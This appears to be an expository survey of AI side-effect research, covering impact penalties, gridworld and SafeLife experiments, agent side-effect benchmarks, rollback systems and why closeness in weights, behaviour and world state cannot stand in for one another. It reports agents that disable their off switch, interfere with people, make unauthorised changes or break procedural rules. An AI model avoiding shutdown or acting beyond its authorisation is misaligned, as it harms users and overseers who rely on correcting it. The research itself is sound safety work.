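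Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real one. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Then

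penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose that after a no-op the agent could earn 10, 10 and 5 points for three auxiliary goals, and that after deleting a folder it could earn 4, 10 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8, which the formula divides by the no-op total of 25. With λ = 0.67, the paper's default, deleting the folder reduces the agent's reward by 0.21.

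The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the agent's designers intended. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals often keeps its ability to pursue the intended goal after the designers correct its reward.

AUP counts gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it, so a measure that counted only losses would give the agent no reason to leave its off switch alone. But counting gains also discourages useful improvements.

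Both measures protect options but allow the arrangement of the world to change. An agent can move every file to an archive with little penalty if it could move them back. However, the measures count only the agent's own options. If the agent encrypts a disk and keeps the only key, it can still restore every file, so the penalty may be small even though the owner is locked out.

### Future tasks

The future-task method gives a reason for caring about options: people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. It adds a bonus for how quickly the agent could reach each possible goal state i from where it now is:

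bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · E[ γ^N_i(s) ]

F(i) is the probability of being given goal i, which the researchers set equal for all states, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that goal. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer earn anything for future tasks that involve the vase.

This bonus alone would encourage interference, since taking the sushi from the customer preserves every future task that involves sushi. The researchers therefore add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and imagine a second agent that has followed it since the start. Both agents then try to reach the goal, and the value of the task depends on the slower one:

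V_i(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)) ]

With γ = 0.99 and a reference agent that needs 20 steps, the value is 0.82 whether the real agent needs 10 steps or 20. If the real agent needs 60, the value falls to 0.55. In the sushi example, the reference agent can never succeed because the customer has eaten the sushi, so the task's value is 0 whatever the real agent does.

In Krakovna and colleagues' formal definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy from the bonus alone, without the task reward. They prove that their method avoids this incentive in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They leave environments with chance events for later work.

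### Results in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested each of the three baselines with three deviation measures in gridworlds. They tried eight values of β for each combination and kept the best, so the results show every design at its best tested setting. They scaled performance so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the failure that each grid tests for.

In a grid where the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, the agent without a penalty pushed the box into a corner and scored 0. It also scored 0 when the penalty was based only on returning to the baseline, whichever of the three baselines was used. With penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored close to 1.

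A penalty with a poorly chosen baseline could be worse than no penalty. In the sushi grid, an unpenalised agent scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline both scored 0. In the conveyor-belt vase grid, the unpenalised agent scored 0.98, but discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0 because the agent put the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three grids. Undiscounted relative reachability also did well in all three with the inaction baseline, because it doesn't penalise reversible changes and the agent therefore had nothing to offset.

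Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids, with 30 random auxiliary goals by default. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome on each grid.

| Agent | Keeps box movable | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves off switch alone | Avoids offsetting | Avoids interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
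| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, no model of the grid | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This isn't strong evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The off-switch results also depend on details of the set-up. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of that test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline.

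The agent without a model failed the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent remains on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. With γ = 0.996, disabling it immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points, and waiting one step first is worth 249. Comparing with a one-step no-op therefore gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. Full AUP avoided the problem by simulating nine steps with a perfect model of the grid.

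The future-task experiments also include a task that requires irreversible actions. The agent collects coins, which then disappear, and can push boxes to where it can't retrieve them. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state didn't help, because the agent lost it on collecting the first coin. In the version with two boxes, the agent with this bonus caused two side effects per episode, as many as with no bonus.

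With an exactly calculated future-task bonus, the agent caused no side effects. It also left the sushi alone with the baseline policy, but interfered in every episode without it. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. In that case, estimating the bonus with a neural network reduced side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04.

### SafeLife

These grids allow at most a few kinds of damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and it can easily destroy green patterns that don't affect its reward.

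The researchers used one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations from random exploration into a single number, which they used as that goal's reward. They then trained the agent with PPO, with and without the AUP penalty. To measure side effects, they compared where the green cells ended up with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO alone | Task reward, relative to PPO alone |
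|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

It is surprising that AUP earned a better reward while causing fewer side effects, and the researchers suspect that its penalty happened to guide learning. They also tested a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. An agent trained with this penalty caused fewer side effects than one trained with AUP when the task was to remove cells, but it usually earned no reward in the task with randomly appearing cells.

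The agents were mostly trained and tested in the same eight environments. In a further experiment on the first task, the side-effect score with eight environments was 2.19 for AUP and 4.25 for PPO, a smaller improvement than the table shows. When every episode took place in a new environment, the best version of AUP scored 3.95 against PPO's 5.04 and earned almost the same reward. AUP therefore prevented only about a fifth of the side effects in new environments.

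The results also depended heavily on the penalty strength, λ. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but reward fell from 30.9 to 12.1. At λ = 5 the agent stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals didn't reliably help. With four instead of one, the agent earned less than a third as much reward and caused more side effects.

### Which changes should count?

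Every impact measure needs some description of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose using millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. They write X for the event that the AI is switched on, and V for one complete set of values for these facts. One of their penalties is

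R = max_V | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |

This makes sense for an AI that forces the future into a few outcomes. It can miss other large changes because it compares the probability of only one set of values at a time. If a million sets are equally likely without the AI, and a different million are equally likely with it, then R is only 0.000001, while the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of the formula could also work. They rule out KL divergence because "the AI is on" has probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

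Even a complete description of the world doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a large amount of oxygen. Relative reachability and AUP don't need a list of features, but they do need a set of states or goals. If developers choose goals that reflect what people value, they may again leave something out, which is the problem impact measures were meant to avoid. The experiments with random goals partly address this problem, since a crude set of goals prevented much of the damage without anyone listing it.

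### Knock-on effects

Small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter, who changes the result of an election because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since many other small events could have done the same. A penalty should compare probabilities calculated before the AI acts. If the choice of breakfast doesn't predictably favour either candidate, it barely changes those probabilities.

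Relative reachability and AUP compare the agent's path with a particular alternative in which it did nothing. In a chaotic environment, the two soon differ in many ways. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a good physics simulator would foresee more of these differences and so have more reason to do nothing. If developers weaken the penalty for these differences until the agent acts, they may also permit serious harm. Comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances might help, but when their paper was written, nobody had turned the idea into a working method.

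Searching for a suitable penalty strength can be unsafe. A developer might start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction could take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its strength after each observed loss. This controls the long-run rate of losses, but it relies on some losses occurring to set the penalty.

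### Other people, other agents and bad predictions

A good baseline removes an agent's reason to stop a customer from eating, but people also respond to what the agent does. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. People who hear that the AI has done something useful may change their plans or policies, and all those changes count as impact. The stepwise baseline handles such responses better because it starts again from the current world at every step.

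Agents that each have a small effect alone can also have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein show how people could exploit this. In their example, one AI calculates the horizontal aim of a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and another calculates the vertical aim. Each assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss whatever answer it gives. Such combined effects are worrying when nobody planned them. If 100 copies of the file-cleaning agent each delete one of 100 backups, each deletion causes little loss until the last one.

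Finally, the agent has to predict what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments took these predictions from a perfect simulator, but a real agent's predictions may be wrong. An agent that wrongly believes a backup exists will treat deletion as reversible, so its penalty for destroying the only copy will be close to zero.

The rollouts can mislead as well. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent considering a jump. If the simulation assumes the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, the agent can't prepare to land, so a safe jump looks dangerous.

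Developers don't always need a perfect model, though. In the future-task grids, agents that estimated the effect of inaction from their own experience did about as well as those with an exact model. In SafeLife, AUP also learned its estimates from experience. Neither result covers delayed harm in an unfamiliar environment, where prediction matters most.

### Side effects of language-model agents

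An agent that works through a shell, email and databases has too many possible states for anyone to calculate relative reachability exactly. Researchers therefore often specify which changes a user has authorised and check for any others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this approach to 201 office tasks in a benchmark called SABench. Eleven frontier models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so success was weak evidence that nothing else had gone wrong.

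SABench uses the permitted changes as its baseline. Comparing the final state with the starting state would instead penalise the agent for doing its job. But somebody has to define which changes are permitted. The risk of unauthorised changes was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but they also occurred in 8.4% of runs on unambiguous tasks that had other traps built in.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents and uses the term "harmful success" for runs that complete a harmless request but also cause damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may not check for damage once the agent has done what they asked. Other harms depend on the state of the system. For example, deleting a duplicate file is harmless unless someone has already deleted the original. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests for this with sequences whose last action seems benign until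 one works out what happened earlier. Its cases are deliberately constructed to be hard in this way, so the benchmark can't show how common they are in ordinary work.

Developers also write rules about side effects. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks a model acting with some autonomy to keep side effects small and to avoid major changes that are hard to reverse unless the user has approved them. This requires no simulator or set of auxiliary goals, but the model has to recognise which changes are hard to reverse and which the user would accept. A program that blocks permanent deletion until a person approves it relies less on the model's judgement, but it needs a correct list of irreversible commands.

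### Snapshots and rollback

Another approach lets the agent act and restores an earlier state if something goes wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the environment and the agent's context, which is the record of the task it is working from. It keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can ask for a rollback itself and keeps a lesson about what went wrong.

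Rollback systems differ in what they restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes reversing a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or deletion. It finds that undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three, although it matters most.

| Safeguard | What it restores or keeps fixed | What it can't undo |
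|---|---|---|
| Memory rollback | What the agent has stored about past work | Anything the agent did with that information |
| Environment snapshot | Files and programs covered by the snapshot | Messages, payments and changes on other systems |
| Compensating action | A remote change that has a working reverse action | Changes with no reverse action, or whose reversal fails |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The current state, until someone approves | Actions the system wrongly treats as reversible |

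*ChronoMem* (2026) saves a new version of an agent's whole long-term memory whenever that memory changes, but does not reverse the agent's effects on third-party services. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that takes snapshots of local data and also records a compensating action, one that would reverse the change, for each remote change. If an agent books a hotel room, the compensating action might be to cancel the booking, which works only if the hotel accepts cancellations.

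Rollback can even cause harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers money and its software then restores a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it tries again with a new reference number, and the bank treats the request as a second transaction. Ordinary programs can often avoid this by repeating exactly the same request, which the bank can recognise as a duplicate, but a language model may word or number the request differently.

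The risk depends on what the software saves. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), LangGraph, a framework for building agents, reruns every step after the chosen checkpoint, including calls to outside tools. CrewAI, another framework, skips tasks that the checkpoint records as complete. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible effects and requires a restored agent either to replay the logged effects or to continue as a separate branch. ACRFence can protect only against effects that someone has identified as irreversible.

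Taking a snapshot before each run of the file-cleaning agent would make every deletion on the disk recoverable while the snapshot exists. If the system keeps snapshots for two weeks and the owner looks for a file after a month, the file can't be recovered. Restoring the whole disk also has the same fault as the starting-state baseline, because it erases whatever other people did during the run. *ACRFence* lists such a problem in Cursor, a code editor, where undoing one agent's changes also reverted those of unrelated agents. The developers should therefore restore only the files that the agent deleted. Even then, they can't reverse what happened while those files were missing, such as a colleague submitting a report without the data she needed.

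## How closeness in the world relates to behaviour and weights

Once somebody restores every file the file-cleaning agent deleted, the disk no longer shows how the agent behaved. An inspector who compares the disk with its starting state will find no damage, whether the agent deleted one file or five hundred. A world that matches its starting state is evidence of a trustworthy policy only if several premises hold, and each can fail separately.

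### How much a clean disk proves

Suppose an inspector doesn't know whether the original agent or the retrained one has just run. The original leaves every file recoverable in 90.5% of runs and the retrained agent in 36.8%. Finding every file recoverable is therefore 2.5 times as likely if the original ran, which is weak evidence that it did, but finding this after five runs in a row by the same agent is 90 times as likely if that agent is the original, which is strong evidence.

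This reasoning assumes that the agent could have deleted something. If it lacked permission, both versions would leave a clean disk every time, and the inspector couldn't tell which one ran, even after a million runs. The same is true if the test contains only files that neither version would ever delete.

In practice, agents often don't get the opportunity to cause harm. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 356 tasks with real tools in isolated containers. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of runs never reached the point where the agent could do the harm, often because it couldn't navigate a website or log in. The researchers excluded these runs from their rates of unsafe behaviour. In the remaining runs, DeepSeek-R1 left the environment in an unsafe state 32.8% of the time. Counting the failed runs as safe would have lowered that rate to about 17%, making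 the model look safer only because it was less capable.

### Behaviour that the final state doesn't record

An agent can also try to do harm and fail, or do harm and then repair it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked each run with a script that examined the final state and a language model judge that reviewed the record of the agent's thoughts and actions. For o3-mini, the scripts found unsafe outcomes in 32.3% of runs, and the judge found unsafe behaviour in 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from harmful text, which the scripts couldn't detect.

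For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge and the script both gave 49.1%, but they often disagreed about individual runs. In about 15% of cases, the judge called a run safe although the script had found damage. Since the totals match, the judge must have called a run unsafe in about as many cases where the script found no damage. Records of actions therefore supplement an inspection of the final state but can't replace it.

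Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, of which only writing changes the environment's state. A customer-service agent can therefore read a record it has no right to see, or invent a refund rule, and still leave the database as it should be. The researchers tested three models on airline and retail tasks and found violations, such as false statements about company policy, in between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. These figures rely on another language model's judgement.

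In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 runs where it got a perfect outcome score. Many of these violations were trivial. The most common violation in Claude's runs, by far, was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn.

Their comparison between models is more informative. They selected runs by three models to have similar success rates, yet the models broke different rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined messages with tool calls 449 times, while o4-mini never did. But only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first verifying the customers' identities.

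Some benchmarks deliberately count only harm that happened. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) counts a safety risk only if the agent's actions observably changed the environment, and *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) leaves out violations that the agent only proposed or that something blocked. This is a sensible way to measure damage, but a blocked deletion is still strong evidence about the policy, because it shows what the agent would have done without the block.

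### Working back from changes to actions

Even an inspector who watches every change to the disk still has to work out which actions caused it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, show exactly how much this can miss. Let μ be a policy's occupancy measure, s a state, a an action and s_next the state that follows. If both policies act in the same environment, then

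KL( μ_π(s, a) ‖ μ_π₀(s, a) ) = KL( μ_π(s, s_next) ‖ μ_π₀(s, s_next) ) + E[ KL( μ_π(a | s, s_next) ‖ μ_π₀(a | s, s_next) ) ]

The left side is the difference in behaviour, including the situations each policy reaches. The first term on the right is the difference in the changes an observer would see. The last term, called inverse dynamics disagreement in the paper, measures how differently the policies bring about the same change.

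The proof uses the divergence between the two policies' joint distributions of s, a and s_next. Once s and a are fixed, s_next has the same distribution under both policies, so including it adds nothing to the left side. The right side splits the same joint divergence in a different order.

Suppose the original agent asks the administrator before 90% of its archiving actions, and a new agent asks before only 10%. If the inspector's record covers only the disk, the changes look identical and the first term on the right is zero. The last term is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76 nats per choice. If the record also includes the agent's messages, each change shows whether the agent asked, so the last term is zero and the difference appears in the first term.

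The last term disappears when only one action could have caused each change. Yang and colleagues expect this to be rare in complex environments. A robotic hand, for example, can reach the same pose through many combinations of joint forces. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues that for robots the gap nearly vanishes anyway. It relies on a property of robot dynamics, so the argument doesn't automatically carry over to an agent that works with files and messages.

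### Inference from a single state

An inspector who sees only the final state has less to go on, but researchers have shown that one state can sometimes reveal a lot. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that enters a room where a person, Alice, has been living. For each possible set of preferences θ, their method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed state s₀:

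p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

The method then picks the preferences that make s₀ most likely. If an intact vase stands in the middle of the room, where Alice could easily have broken it, the method infers that she was avoiding the vase, so the robot avoids it too.

The method must be given a description of how the environment works and which features of it might matter, and it assumes that Alice acts roughly rationally. Even under these conditions, it failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the method inferred almost no preference and the robot broke it. In another test, a toy train was still running and one of its two spare batteries was gone. The method couldn't distinguish a wish to keep the train running from a dislike of batteries.

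*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots. Given a simulator and a single state of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, the method learned to reproduce the skill. Few policies could have led to that state, which included the speeds of the joints as well as their positions, whereas almost any policy, including one that does nothing, could leave a disk unchanged. The researchers recognise that without information about the starting state, their method could infer that nothing had changed and the policy was to do nothing, though this didn't happen in their experiments.

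### Evidence that would support the inference

Developers who want to learn about the file-cleaning agent's policy should therefore give it working permissions on a disposable copy of the disk. The copy should contain files that a careless agent would delete, and the test should include events such as a full archive. Developers should log every command, including those that fail or that another program blocks, and take snapshots during the run to catch damage that the agent later repairs.

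They also need enough trials. If the choices are independent and resemble those in real use, 3,000 choices without a deletion rule out a deletion probability of 0.001 or more with 95% confidence. The original agent would pass this test 74% of the time. The test could still miss the filename trigger described earlier.

Even perfect evidence about a network's behaviour reveals little about its weights, because a copy with its hidden units reordered would have different weights but give the same results on every test.

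### Imitating a demolition crew

Staying close to a reference policy protects the world only as well as the reference policy does. Suppose a demolition crew works for 20 steps, and at each step it knocks down a section of a building with probability 0.95 and otherwise waits. A robot that imitates the crew perfectly has zero divergence from the crew's policy, and it knocks down 19 sections on average.

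A robot that always waits leaves the building untouched, but its divergence from the crew is 20 × ln(1/0.05), or about 60 nats. A KL penalty with the crew as its reference therefore favours demolition, while a penalty on distance from the starting state favours waiting.

For closeness in behaviour and closeness in world state to agree, developers have to define the baseline as what the reference policy would have produced. Let P₀ be the distribution of final states under the reference policy and B the baseline distribution, and suppose the distance between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. A perfect copy of the reference policy also produces P₀, so if B differs from P₀, the copy has a nonzero distance from the baseline and counts as having changed the world.

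When B equals P₀, the final states diverge no more than the whole runs do, by the data-processing inequality. A robot within 0.01 nats of the crew over the whole run is therefore also within 0.01 nats of the crew in the final state. Close final states still don't imply close runs, because a robot could knock down the same sections and leave the same rubble without putting up safety barriers.

The inaction baseline is the case where the reference policy is to do nothing. The future-task method from Krakovna and colleagues uses such a baseline. Its bonus depends on the slower of the agent, which needs N steps to reach the goal, and the reference agent, which needs N′. Since γ is less than 1,

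γ^max(N, N′) ≤ γ^N′

The right side is the total bonus the agent would receive by following the baseline policy. So in an environment without chance events, no policy can earn a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. If the agent has no other task, following the reference policy is also an optimal way to protect the world relative to this baseline.

That doesn't make the reference policy safe. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline policy to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for those outcomes, which may be bad. If the crew's work were the default, the loss of the building wouldn't count as a side effect.

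Because of chance events, two runs of the original file-cleaning agent on identical disks end with different files missing about 18% of the time. To compare two policies, developers therefore have to look at distributions over many runs or expose both policies to the same random events.

The two kinds of penalty differ even when they share a reference. A KL penalty toward a policy that always does nothing is infinite for any agent that might act, but an impact measure with the inaction baseline can still let the agent archive files, because anyone can reverse that.

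### All eight combinations

Whether a system counts as near or far depends on the distance and the threshold. The table below compares versions of the file-cleaning agent with the original, using these limits:

- **Weights:** near if the Euclidean distance is at most 1% of the length of the original weight vector.
- **Behaviour:** near if the KL divergence, with the new policy first, is at most 0.01 nats per choice.
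- **World:** near if at most 10% of runs end with any of the starting files gone for good.

The model has 7 billion weights of size 0.01, and changing one weight in its final layer is enough to change how often it deletes. Reordering the hidden units throughout the network, or training a new network of the same shape from scratch, puts unrelated values in most positions, so the distance from the original weights is about as large as the length of the original weight vector or larger.

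| Weights | Behaviour | World | Example | Weight distance; divergence per choice; runs with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Near | The original agent on the real disk | 0%; 0 nats; 9.5% |
| Near | Near | Far | The retrained agent on the real disk | 0.003%; 0.0014 nats; 63% |
| Near | Far | Near | A narrow fine-tune that chooses deletion half the time, but nobody executes its commands | 0.01%; 3.9 nats; 0% |
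| Near | Far | Far | The same fine-tune on the real disk | 0.01%; 3.9 nats; almost 100% |
| Far | Near | Near | The original with its hidden units reordered, in the same sandbox | About 100%; 0 nats; 0% |
| Far | Near | Far | The retrained agent with its hidden units reordered, on the real disk | About 100%; 0.0014 nats; 63% |
| Far | Far | Near | A separately trained agent that deletes half the files, then restores them all | Over 100%; 3.9 nats; 0% |
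| Far | Far | Far | The same agent without the restoration | Over 100%; 3.9 nats; almost 100% |

Other limits or measurements would change the labels. If the limit allowed at most 5% of runs to end with a loss, even the original agent would count as far in the world. If the 0.01-nat limit applied to the whole run, the retrained agent, at 1.40 nats, would count as far in behaviour. If the hidden units were matched up before measuring, the reordered copies of both agents would count as near in weights.

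None of the three kinds of closeness implies another without further premises. Even two together don't imply the third. The retrained agent, the fine-tune whose commands nobody executes and the reordered original are each close in two respects and far in the third.

The right assumptions can rule out some combinations of near and far. Suppose developers limit the divergence of the whole run to 0.01 nats, keep the environment the same, and measure closeness in the world by how far the chance of a loss moves from the original agent's 9.5%. By Pinsker's inequality, that chance can move by at most about 7 percentage points. If any change of up to 10 points counts as near in the world, no agent can be near in behaviour and far in the world. But even the strictest limit on changes to the world would not rule out the fine-tune whose commands nobody executes, since the files stay the same whatever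 it chooses.

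## Errors from treating the three as interchangeable

People often leave out the premises they need to get from one kind of closeness to another. The developers of the file-cleaning agent might argue as follows for releasing the retrained version without new tests:

1. The original agent was safe.
2. The retrained agent is close to the original.
3. An agent that is close to a safe agent is also safe.
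4. Therefore the retrained agent is safe.

The argument seems sound only because "close" changes meaning between premises 2 and 3, a mistake called equivocation. Developers tend to support premise 2 with whatever they can easily measure, such as the retrained agent's weights, which may have moved by only 0.003% of their original length. But premise 3 is plausible only for a kind of closeness that limits harm, such as a small divergence over a whole run in the same environment. Retraining raised the chance of losing a file from 9.5% to 63%, so premise 3 is false if "close" refers to weights, and premise 2 is false if it refers to what happens to the disk.

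To repair the argument, developers need a premise that connects the two meanings. Write D_m for the distance they measured and D_s for the distance that matters for safety. The missing premise is

if D_m(new, old) ≤ δ, then D_s(new, old) ≤ ε

The original agent must also be safe by a large enough margin to allow for a change of size ε. Suppose the disk's owner accepts a 10% chance of losing a file in each run. The original agent's risk is only about half a percentage point below that limit. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of up to 0.00005 nats over the whole run would keep the new agent within the limit, but the retrained agent's divergence is 1.40 nats.

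### "Only a small share of the weights was trained"

A small number of trained weights can cause a large change in behaviour, as the experiments with 100 large weights and rank-1 adapters show. A team would therefore be wrong to conclude that a rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can't have changed the model much because it has only 0.4% as many trainable numbers as the matrix itself.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider a cautious version of the inference from closeness in parameters to closeness in behaviour in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the European Commission's research centre. They list the number of changed weights and the size of the update among measures that might predict how much fine-tuning changes behaviour, but say that researchers would have to test these predictions experimentally for each training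 method. They know of no technique that limits how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

The inference is reasonable when the trained weights can't affect the choice. Suppose the developers add a separate output that labels the language of each file, and train only that output's weights. If the agent never reads the labels, its deletion probabilities can't change. A team that has trained and tested a hundred similar adapters on the same model also has some reason to expect the next one to behave like the others, at least on common inputs.

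### "The KL penalty keeps its effects small"

A KL penalty discourages changes in output probabilities and does not directly limit changes in the world. To infer that an agent's effects are small, developers need to know that the divergence stayed small, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. They also need to know the total divergence over a whole run in the environment where the agent will work, and the reference policy's own effects must be acceptable.

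Even then, the limit may be far too loose for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster occurs in one in a million of the original agent's runs, and the developers want to guarantee that it occurs in at most one in 100,000 of the new agent's. A limit on KL divergence can guarantee this only if it is at most about 0.000014 nats for the whole run. The retrained file-cleaning agent diverges from the original by 100 times that much in a single choice.

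Inferring a small change in world state from a small change in behaviour is safer for a chatbot if no program executes its replies. If its developers measure a small divergence per complete reply, on prompts like those its users send, no type of reply can have become much more common overall. This guarantee is useful as long as no single reply can do great harm.

### "Each update was small, so the total change is small"

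Suppose the developers release ten updates, each of which multiplies the odds of deletion by 1.26. No single update looks alarming, but together they raise the probability from 0.0001 to about 0.001. Inferring from the small size of each update that the total change is within the limit assumes that there are few enough updates, or that enough of them cancel out.

For an ordinary distance, such as Euclidean distance between weights, the total can't exceed the sum of the steps:

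D(θ_n, θ₀) ≤ Σ_k D(θ_k, θ_{k−1})

Distance between weights obeys the triangle inequality, so ten updates of at most 1 unit each move the weights at most 10 units. KL divergence does not obey it, so after a series of trust-region updates, the divergence between the first and last policies can be much larger than the sum of the divergences for each update.

The choice of measure also affects whether anyone notices the drift. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose scoring a model on four broad abilities and comparing the scores before and after a change. If four updates each raise a different score by 1 point, the largest change in any one score is still 1 after all four, but the sum of the changes is 4. They recommend the sum, partly because it tracks successive changes.

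Changes are easier to detect when developers compare each version with the original instead of its predecessor. The first update raises the probability of deletion from 0.0001 to 0.000126. Developers would need about 1.3 million test choices from each version to make that difference twice its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. To compare the original with the tenth update by the same standard, they would need only about 5,400 from each.

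The inference could enter regulation through rules on model updates. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, recommends that European regulators generally not require a new assessment after a routine update. It recognises that small updates can add up to a substantial change, so it suggests that regulators consider periodic checks of the cumulative effect, weighed against the extra burden on companies. Without such checks, the proposed rule would depend on the assumption that small updates add up to only a small change.

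### "It did little in the trial, so its dispositions are unchanged"

A trial may end with little visible change because the agent lacked permission, failed at the task or repaired the damage before anyone looked. The trial's record supports a conclusion about the agent's dispositions only if an agent with different dispositions would probably have left a different record.

Developers can check this premise by running the same trial on a version they know is worse. In a trial of only 100 choices, even the retrained agent would have about a 90% chance of deleting nothing, so a result with no deletions would be very weak evidence.

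The trial's usefulness also depends on what it measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model's abilities may stay the same while its propensities, and therefore its risk, change. If developers score the file-cleaning agent only on how much space it frees, they may find that it is as capable as before without learning how readily it deletes files.

The inference is more reasonable after a long trial in realistic conditions. CERRE describes how companies test new versions on a random share of their users or offer them to selected customers before release. If each version of the file-cleaning agent made 100,000 choices in such a trial, the retrained one would delete about 100 files and the original about 10. Developers who logged deletions would notice the difference, though they could still miss a dangerous response to an input that never came up.

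### "It is the same checkpoint, so the old safety tests still apply"

Some earlier evidence about a model still applies if its weights are identical. If the prompts, sampling settings and surrounding software are also unchanged, the model gives the same probabilities for the same inputs. People are mistaken when they also assume that the inputs and the environment have stayed the same, for example after connecting the agent to live tools.

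Changes elsewhere can undermine a system that nobody has modified. The paper from CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from two vendors. One estimates how risky surgery is for each patient. The other monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm less readily for those with low risk scores. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward system's weights haven't changed, but the scores it receives no longer resemble those in its validation tests, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

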